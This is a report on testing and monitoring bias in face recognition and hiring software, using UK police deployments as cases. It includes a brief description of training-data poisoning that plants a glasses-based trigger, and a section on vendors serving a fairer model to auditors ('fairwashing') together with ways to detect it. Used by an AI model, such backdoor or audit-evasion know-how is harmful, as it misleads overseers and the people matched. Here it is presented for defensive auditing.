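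*Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with over a million training images and reaches a similar conclusion. The table gives the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every group has the same error rate and 1 when one group has all the errors. RFW and BFW are public test sets, and RFW uses harder pairs of faces.

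| Training data and network | False matches, RFW | False matches, BFW | Missed matches, RFW | Missed matches, BFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced, smaller network | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Unbalanced, smaller network | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Balanced, larger network | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

On BFW, balanced data roughly halved the inequality in false matches. On RFW it made no difference, but that result is weak evidence. The RFW scores for false matches move in steps of about 0.06, which is consistent with each score resting on only about 11 false matches. Missed matches were more unequal with the balanced data on both test sets. The unbalanced dataset was also larger, which may account for some of these differences.

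The last row matters most to an auditor because the larger network made errors less equally in all four columns, even though its training data were the same as in the first row. In *Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems*, Jaiswal, Basu and colleagues (2025) studied software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. They likewise found that the model's design and training objective, as well as the data, affected disparities. The same model also appeared biased in opposite directions across three test sets, each balanced by sex, so an output test can mislead too if its pictures differ from the deployer's.

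Training data are more useful for groups that a test barely covers. If the vendor's records include almost nobody with a facial disfigurement, for example, the tester has a reason to recruit people who have one, though the records cannot establish the error rate for that group.

The strongest argument for seeing the training data is that it may contain evidence of hidden triggers. An attacker who adds doctored photographs to a training set can teach the software to match anyone wearing a certain patterned pair of glasses with a chosen person. If none of the recruits wears those glasses, 3,988 walks past a camera will not reveal the trigger. A search of the training data might find the doctored pictures, though it would have to pick out a few among a million or more. A dishonest vendor could also remove them from the copy it shows.

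The training data would also show whether the vendor had trained on the test faces and whether it had obtained the data lawfully. For tools that score people, the most useful fact is often which outcome the tool learned to predict, which the vendor can disclose in a sentence.

Most of this information is useful mainly to someone who can make the vendor retrain its software. A police force that learned why Corsight's software recognised Black people more often would still have to choose between changing the threshold, asking for a new version and stopping use of the software. It needs the error rates to make that choice, and those come from testing. A regulator with power over the vendor has a much better reason to demand the data.

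### When the tester gets a different model

Output testing depends on the vendor giving the tester the same system as everyone else. A vendor that recognises a tester can serve a fairer model during the test and switch back afterwards, a practice researchers call fairwashing.

In the earlier hiring example, a tool passed 120 of 400 men and 66 of 300 women, an impact ratio of 0.73. A dishonest vendor could reach the four-fifths mark by changing only six answers so that 72 women pass, and nothing in the 700 answers would look odd.

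Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove that an auditor in this position can never detect the manipulation, provided the altered answers meet the fairness threshold. Either some set of answers would pass the test, in which case the vendor can return it, or no set would, in which case even an honest vendor fails and the test is useless. More queries don't help. The proof assumes that:

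- the auditor's only source of answers is an interface run by the vendor
- the vendor can tell the auditor's queries from those of ordinary users
- the vendor knows the queries and the fairness measure before it answers
- the auditor has no independent evidence of what the answers should be

Such interfaces may differ from what users see. During the 2024 European elections, researchers found large discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one. Discrepancies can have innocent causes, so they do not prove intent to deceive.

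Removing the last assumption helps only partly. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues gave the auditor a set of cases with known answers. If the vendor knows those cases, it can always find answers that look both fair and honest, so the auditor has to keep the cases private. Even then, vendors in the experiments could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. With up to 5,000 queries, the auditor could eliminate the hidden gap for one easy task, judging whether a person in a photograph was smiling, but not for harder ones such as predicting employment from census data.

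Face recognition is relatively easy to test because the tester knows the right answers. A vendor can't fake a correct match without recognising the face, though it could submit a slower, better model than the one it sells. Hiring tools are easier to disguise because the tester has no right answers to check them against.

Some researchers have designed "manipulation-proof" audits. According to *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024), these audits require that the vendor never change an answer it has given and that the auditor know what type of model it is testing. Buyers of commercial software can seldom count on either condition.

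### Testing through the ordinary account

A deployer has an advantage over a regulator here, because it is an ordinary user. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues recommend comparing the vendor's test interface with a second source that the vendor does not control, which can be the normal user interface. An employer could do this as follows:

1. Open a dummy vacancy, so that test applications do not compete with real people.
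2. Submit the test cases through the accounts that recruiters normally use, spread over several weeks. A thousand near-identical résumés in one night would reveal the test.
3. Send the same cases to the vendor's test interface, if there is one, and compare the answers.
4. Resubmit some identical cases through the normal account, to see how often answers change by chance.
5. Ask the vendor to explain any larger difference, which may turn out to be an update.

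The two sources need not match perfectly. In one of the researchers' experiments, the auditor had to infer people's sex from their names, which was right 94.2% of the time. With an honest vendor, 127 cross-checks would then produce about seven mismatches on average, and 13 or more only about 3% of the time. If the vendor had altered a tenth of the answers, there would be almost 19 on average. In the experiment, the auditor detected manipulation 70% of the time with 127 cross-checks among 750 queries. The auditor must measure the method's error rate rather than rely on the vendor's figure, because a vendor could hide manipulation by inflating it.

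The contract should permit unannounced tests, which may otherwise breach the vendor's terms. If the vendor always serves its fair model to the deployer's ordinary account, the deployer's applicants get fair treatment and the deployer has lost nothing.

For software that runs on the deployer's own computers, the laboratory should test a copy taken from those computers, not one the vendor supplies for testing. The laboratory can also record the program's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that the deployer can easily check later installations against it.

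### Between outputs and full access

| Arrangement | What it proves | Cost | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics on the training data | What the vendor is willing to state | A few days' work for the vendor | Some developers, in model and data cards |
| Secure room or on-site visit | What the evaluator saw there | Weeks of skilled work, plus security checks and contracts | METR at Anthropic and OpenAI; nuclear inspectors |
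| Trusted third party | That a competent outsider reached a conclusion from confidential evidence | An evaluator's fee, which customers can share | National Physical Laboratory; financial auditors |
| Cryptographic proof | That a secret model meets a precise mathematical statement | Far more computing than running the model | Researchers; not yet auditors |

Summary statistics can mislead even when they are true. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) argues that photographs with the same ethnic label do not contribute equally to accuracy for that group, so a dataset with equal numbers of photographs from each group may still be unbalanced. The figures that reflect badly on the vendor are probably the most reliable, as they are in model cards.

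An evaluator can examine the data on the vendor's computers in a secure room and leave without a copy. EU law provides for such "data vaults" when researchers study large online platforms. The evaluator still has to rely on the vendor's word that the product was trained on those data. Retraining the model on them would check this, but it would be expensive. Casper and colleagues describe a cheaper arrangement, in which the evaluator develops tests on mock data and the vendor runs them on the real data.

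An outside evaluator can share its conclusions about a model without sharing the evidence. Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, a company that uses another firm's model would learn how the model performs in the company's own setting without seeing the developer's secrets. The company has to trust the evaluator, so it should ask what access the evaluator had and who paid for the evaluation.

Cryptographic proofs would remove much of that need for trust. With a zero-knowledge proof, a vendor can convince a buyer that a statement about its model is true without revealing the model. The vendor could commit to one fixed model and prove that it produced every answer, which would prevent the swap described above. It could also prove that the model's error rates on an agreed dataset stay within a limit, but not that the dataset resembles the people on a given street. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and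 colleagues describe the existing schemes as intrusive, technically restrictive and not yet adopted, so a deployer buying a system today should not wait for them.

### Sharing one test

A small police force or a firm with 50 employees cannot afford most of this, but it uses the same products as larger organisations. The National Physical Laboratory has already tested three vendors' software with one set of recruits. Most of the cost of such a test is recruiting people and checking who they are, so each further product adds relatively little. The Home Office's *Facial recognition technology tests* (2025) contains two of the laboratory's reports. One covers an Idemia algorithm intended for a new national service. The other covers the Cognitec software, which all police forces use to search the national database, so one test of it serves every force.

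Deployers can also share the recruiting. If ten police forces used the same software, version and threshold, each could recruit 88 people from each group, and the combined sample would be large enough to detect a gap between true positive identification rates of 92% and 88%. They would also have to analyse each force's results separately, because cameras and lighting differ. Employers can do the same with a vendor's hiring tool, provided each also gets its own figures.

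Any gap in the test affects everyone in the pool. The laboratory has no separate results for people of Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi backgrounds, so a force in Leicester or Bradford has good reason to pay for extra test participants.

A vendor that pays and chooses its own tester can shop around for a favorable result. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank whose securities did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. They propose that companies pay compulsory fees into a fund whose administrator would select the evaluator. The fees would resemble those that American drug companies have paid since 1992 for the government's review of their medicines. The fund would need legislation and would start with frontier developers.

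A voluntary fund is easier to set up. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum start one, but the Forum is the developers' own association and could lose interest after an embarrassing result. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, but the board still relies on Meta for further money.

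A government is not a neutral payer either. The Home Office commissions tests of software that it wants police to use more. Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the Cognitec system was biased, but the government did not publish the laboratory's report until 4 December 2025. A deployer that joins a pool can ask for safeguards against this:

- The evaluator, not the payer, decides what the report says, and it publishes by a date fixed in advance.
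- The vendor may remove genuine secrets, and the report states whether the removals affect its conclusions.
- Evaluators own no shares in the vendor and do not sell it advice on fixing what they find.

Buyers with little money can still contribute ordinary accounts, which a laboratory lacks. If 20 employers each submit 50 of the laboratory's test cases through their normal logins, the vendor will find it much harder to recognise the test, and the laboratory can compare the answers with those it received directly.

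## Watching the system in use and deciding when to stop

A test covers one version of a system over a few days, with the people who took part. After the test, the vendor updates the software, staff add pictures from new sources, and different people walk past the cameras. Under *Bridges*, a public body's equality duty continues through these changes, and employers and hospitals have the same practical reason to keep checking. A system's everyday records are less useful for detecting bias than their volume suggests.

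### What live figures leave out

By February 2026 Essex Police had scanned 2,586,230 faces and counted four false alerts. The force can find out the ethnicity of those four people, but not of everyone it scanned. Under the policy it shares with Kent, the software automatically and immediately deletes the facial template of anyone who does not match the watchlist. The force therefore cannot calculate a false alert rate for each ethnic group.

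After the Cambridge trial, according to Jennings, the force planned a quarterly review of alerts, interventions and outcomes by age, gender and ethnicity. The review covers only people whom the software flagged. If the force began to record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists, it could compare that with the ethnicity of the people it correctly flagged, but it has too few alerts to detect a moderate gap.

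Suppose 10% of the people on a watchlist are Black, and the system recognises 60% of them when they pass the cameras and 50% of the others. That is about the gap the Cambridge researchers found. If all groups are equally likely to pass, about 12% of correct alerts will be for Black people, compared with 10% if there were no gap. Essex has recently had roughly 130 alerts a quarter, so reviewers would see about 15 for Black people instead of 13, and chance alone can easily produce anything from 7 to 19. They would need about 2,400 alerts, or more than four years' worth, for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

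### Planting people whom the force knows

A force can get round the deletion by sending volunteers past its cameras during ordinary deployments:

1. It records each volunteer's age, sex and ethnicity with their consent, and adds their photographs to the watchlist with a label that tells officers not to stop them.
2. Each volunteer scans a badge when walking past the cameras.
3. Afterwards, staff compare the badge records with the alerts. A walk without an alert is a miss.

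The badge records supply the denominator, so the force need not keep any data about other passers-by. To detect a difference between rates of 60% and 50%, it would need about 385 volunteers in each group if each counted once. At the recent pace of about 65 deployments a year, it could reach that number in a year with six volunteers from each group at every deployment, or fewer if each walked past several times.

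This method does not work for false alerts, because Essex has had only about one for every 650,000 faces. To test for them, the force should keep the volunteers' video and run it against a very long watchlist, as the National Physical Laboratory does.

Replaying recent footage takes even less work. After its first false alert, in October 2024, the force reran that day's footage with the same watchlist but a threshold of 40 instead of 55. The live system had flagged five people, four of them correctly. The replay flagged the same five and four more, who appeared on inspection to be people on the watchlist. If they were, the live system had caught four of eight wanted people, close to the 50.7% that the Cambridge researchers later measured. Jennings took the replay to suggest that there were "no issues with the software". Eight people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the force keeps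 footage for up to 31 days and could repeat the test every month.

### What to log and when to test again

For each alert or search, a deployer should log the picture and where it came from, the score, the threshold, the software version, what the officer decided before acting, and what turned out to be true. For each deployment, it should also log the number of faces scanned, the place, and the size and make-up of the watchlist. Someone should examine every false alert within days. Comparisons between groups can wait until there are enough cases, which may mean making them once a year.

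Some changes call for a new test whatever the calendar says:

| Change | What it may alter | Smallest useful retest |
|---|---|---|
| New software version | Every error rate, and the meaning of the threshold | Run saved test footage through the old and new versions |
| New threshold | The balance between misses and false alerts | Recalculate the error rates from saved scores |
| Longer or different watchlist | False alerts, and which groups they affect | Run the footage against the new list |
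| New source of pictures, such as family snapshots | Misses and false alerts | Add pictures of that kind to the test watchlist |
| New cameras, sites or season | Mostly misses | Send volunteers past the cameras on site |
| New population | Error rates for groups that the first test barely covered | Recruit people from those groups |

The same reasoning applies elsewhere. A hospital, for example, should check its sepsis scores again when it opens a ward with different patients.

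### The Essex pause

The Essex cameras produced three false alerts, on 18, 23 and 26 August 2025, after only one in the previous year. The force stopped its deployments on the day of the third alert.

Essex had not breached any official limit. The College of Policing's benchmark of one false alert per 1,000 faces would have allowed almost 2,600 false alerts by then, so a force that waited to reach it would never have stopped. Essex reacted to a departure from its own record, which is a much more sensitive signal. It could have stopped earlier, because the first of the three came from a tiny picture, which Essex and Corsight thought they had blocked after October 2024. Staff could have tested that fix in a minute by trying to upload a thumbnail.

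The force has given two reasons for the pause. Jennings attributes it to the false alerts, but also lists it among the responses to the Cambridge study. In a statement to Biometric Update, the force cited only the potential bias in correct identifications. The problems need different remedies, and the force tried both. The software now ignores faces in the live video until they are 60 pixels wide, up from 50, and rejects watchlist pictures with faces narrower than 100 pixels. Corsight also changed the algorithm to reduce the disparity in correct identifications and said it was working on further improvements.

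Auditors from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) visited in November 2025, during the pause. The force had consented to the audit, according to the ICO's *Essex Police* (2026). The auditors found a "reasonable" level of assurance on data protection for live facial recognition and a "high" level for retrospective searches, which use still pictures. The ICO published the results on 17 March 2026 and said Essex had to "reduce the risks" before further deployments, according to Computer Weekly.

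The ratings are not evidence that the software treats ethnic groups alike. The ICO had explained in Police Professional's *ICO steps up scrutiny of police use of FRT* that its audits look at governance and the use of personal information "rather than a detailed assessment of the technology". Muncaster (2026) reports in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* that by August 2026 the ICO had audited five forces and found that they complied better for live than for retrospective facial recognition. The ICO wanted better records, training and senior oversight, and checks on accuracy and bias. The forces accepted all 107 of its recommendations at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*.

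The Cambridge and National Physical Laboratory reports came out a few days before the Essex audit and reached different conclusions about whether the gap in correct identifications could be due to chance. Essex Police said it was now confident enough to restart. It issued a revised policy on 2 April and resumed deployments that month.

### Whether old tests cover the new version

Both studies tested the software before Corsight changed it. The Cambridge trial took place in February 2025 and the laboratory's test in May, and Jennings lists no outside test of the updated algorithm.

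Sky News reports that the force believes the update has corrected the problem. Jennings also relies on the two older studies to justify keeping the threshold at 55. These positions are hard to reconcile. If the update substantially changed how the software scores Black and white faces, the old studies no longer establish the error rates at 55. If it did not, the gap is probably still there.

The regulator has not ruled on the update. In the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney wrote that every force must "fully understand the systems they rely on" and test routinely for bias. Using an untested update does not meet that standard. Big Brother Watch criticised the force for apparently taking the company's claims at face value when it first deployed the system, and noted that the problem emerged only after 2.5 million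 scans. The same criticism applies to the update, because the force has only Corsight's word that it fixes the problem. A retest would not satisfy the campaigners, who oppose general use of the technology even if it is accurate.

Some of the old results probably still apply. The stricter picture rules only remove comparisons, so they should not increase false alerts, although they may cause more misses. The old results may not apply to a changed algorithm, because an adjustment that narrows the gap in correct identifications can widen the gap in false ones. The laboratory still has its 2022 footage and could run the new version on it without recruiting anyone, and the force should have asked for that before April.

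Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* relays a company announcement that 22 deployments since then covered 353,000 faces and led to 173 alerts and 57 arrests, with no false matches. Even at the old rate of four false alerts in 2.59 million faces, there was a 58% chance of seeing none in 353,000. Officers intervened after only 143 of the 173 alerts, and it is hard to tell whether an alert was correct if nobody speaks to the person.

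After the pause, the system produced one alert for every 2,000 faces, compared with one for every 7,400 before it. The updated software may recognise more people, or the force may have used longer watchlists or chosen better locations. Only a controlled test could separate these explanations, and the change is large enough to justify one.

### The national database

The police had much longer to respond to the bias in the Cognitec software, which searches 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Home Office upgraded the algorithm in 2021. In its tests the following year, the upgraded algorithm made seven times as many correct matches, but it also produced more false positives for women than for men, and its performance varied across racial groups, according to Wilding and Boffey. The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory's study in winter 2023,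 and police chiefs learned the results in September 2024.

The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, kept the higher threshold for only a month, because forces complained that a "once effective tactic" now produced "results of limited benefit". The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, or about 10,500 fewer leads a month at the 25,000 monthly searches mentioned in the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

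But a lead may not be the right person. In laboratory tests with sharp photographs, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removed every wrong match and lost about seven percentage points of correct ones. With blurred stills from shop cameras, the higher threshold would lose more correct matches, but many of the 10,500 were probably wrong. The council could have checked a random sample of them against the outcomes of the investigations. It could also have kept the weaker matches and marked them as weak, so that officers would need separate evidence before approaching anyone.

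It is debatable whether the reversal breached the equality duty. The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold significantly reduced the impact of bias, and the Court of Appeal lets a public body decide how much weight to give equality once it has rigorously considered it. Pete Fussey, a professor who formerly reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and doubted it would survive legal scrutiny. The council's case is probably weakest on rigour, because it counted the leads that investigators lost, but there is no sign that it estimated how many innocent people the higher threshold would have spared.

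The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use. The Home Office has said that the software, at its operational setting, finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database. Judging by the laboratory's results, that means a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the disparities in wrong matches were large.

The ICO learned of the bias only in late November 2025, 14 months after the police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Keaney called this "disappointing" because her office had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

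By then the Home Office had bought a replacement, which it said could run at settings with no significant variation between groups. It planned an operational trial for early 2026. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Either the replacement had not yet replaced the old algorithm when the inspection took place, or it had not solved the problem.

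### Human review in practice

In the meantime, the Home Office relied on people to catch the errors. A trained operator compares the faces, and an investigator then reviews the match and looks for other evidence. In December 2025 the Home Office said that these checks had always been in place and that police had reissued the guidance on them. It also asked the inspectorate to examine how forces use the system.

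The inspectors found the checks unreliable. According to Bot Mutiny, some investigators did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match, and others did not know that a match is only intelligence. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took "inappropriate investigative action". Users also uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several people, which makes the software's results less reliable even before anyone reviews them.

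Such lapses matter because police run so many searches. They ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. Reviewers therefore had to judge possible suspects in about 215,000 searches that year. If they wrongly accepted a stranger in one of every 1,000 of those searches, police would pursue about 215 innocent people.

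Nobody knows how many wrongful arrests have resulted from searches of the national database. As of November 2025 forces had reported none, but CaraComp also relays the inspectors' finding that police do not always log their searches, so people might never learn that a match had put them under suspicion. Human review failed to prevent the wrongful arrest of Choudhury, which Liberty Investigates reported in February 2026.

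Human review does little better on the street. Officers approached or stopped the wrong person in at least three of the four false alerts in Essex. In two of those cases, Jennings found that the person did resemble the photograph. An officer with a few seconds to compare two similar faces can hardly be blamed for agreeing with the software.

A deployer can test its reviewers the same way it tests its software. It can add pairs of lookalikes known to be different people to the ordinary queue and count how often staff accept them as matches. If reviewers reject 300 such pairs without a mistake, their error rate on pairs like these is probably below 1%. The deployer should compare the results by ethnic group, since people tend to be worse at telling apart faces from groups they know less well. It can also require an investigator to enter some independent evidence, such as phone location or a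 witness, before the system allows an arrest request, which would do more than another reminder.

### When to suspend, limit or end use

A deployer should write its stopping rules before it has a reason to resist them. For a system like the one in Essex, a rule might be to pause after two false alerts within 100,000 faces. At the force's overall false alert rate, chance alone would trigger this pause in about one of every 90 blocks of 100,000 faces, so unnecessary pauses would be uncommon. Other grounds for suspending use immediately are a fault that returns after a repair, an untested update, a failure of the logs, and serious unexplained harm.

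Limiting use makes sense when the deployer knows which conditions are safe. The deployer can raise the threshold, reject poor-quality images, shorten the watchlist or keep the system for the most serious cases. The restriction should stay until a test supports lifting it. In the national database case, complaints about usefulness ended the higher threshold, although nobody had shown that the bias had gone.

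A deployer should stop using a system if the vendor cannot correct a serious disparity by an agreed date or refuses an independent retest. It should also stop if the system is useful only at a setting that wrongs too many people. Fussey asked whether that was true of the national database. The police could find out by counting correct identifications at the higher threshold.

Who decides whether to stop also matters. In Essex, the officer who authorises deployments also writes the equality assessment, although a working group and a strategic board monitored the risks. For the national database, the police forces that wanted more leads got the safeguard removed. Any operator should be able to stop a system, but restarting it should need the agreement of someone who does not depend on its results.

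### The record to keep

A deployer that has to defend its decisions to a court or regulator needs a dated file, which should contain:

- every test, with the version, threshold, watchlist and number of people in each group
- every update, with the vendor's description of what changed and the result of the retest
- false alerts, known misses and complaints, with their causes if the deployer found them
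- each decision to continue, limit, pause or restart, with the evidence available that day, the alternatives, the reasons and the name of the person who decided
- when the deployer told the regulator, other users of the system and the people affected

The file should separate what the deployer measured from what the vendor reported. In Essex, for instance, the entry for the update would record Corsight's claim that it had reduced the disparity, and the column for independent confirmation would stay empty until someone runs the test. Jennings set the next review of the Essex assessment for 31 October 2026.
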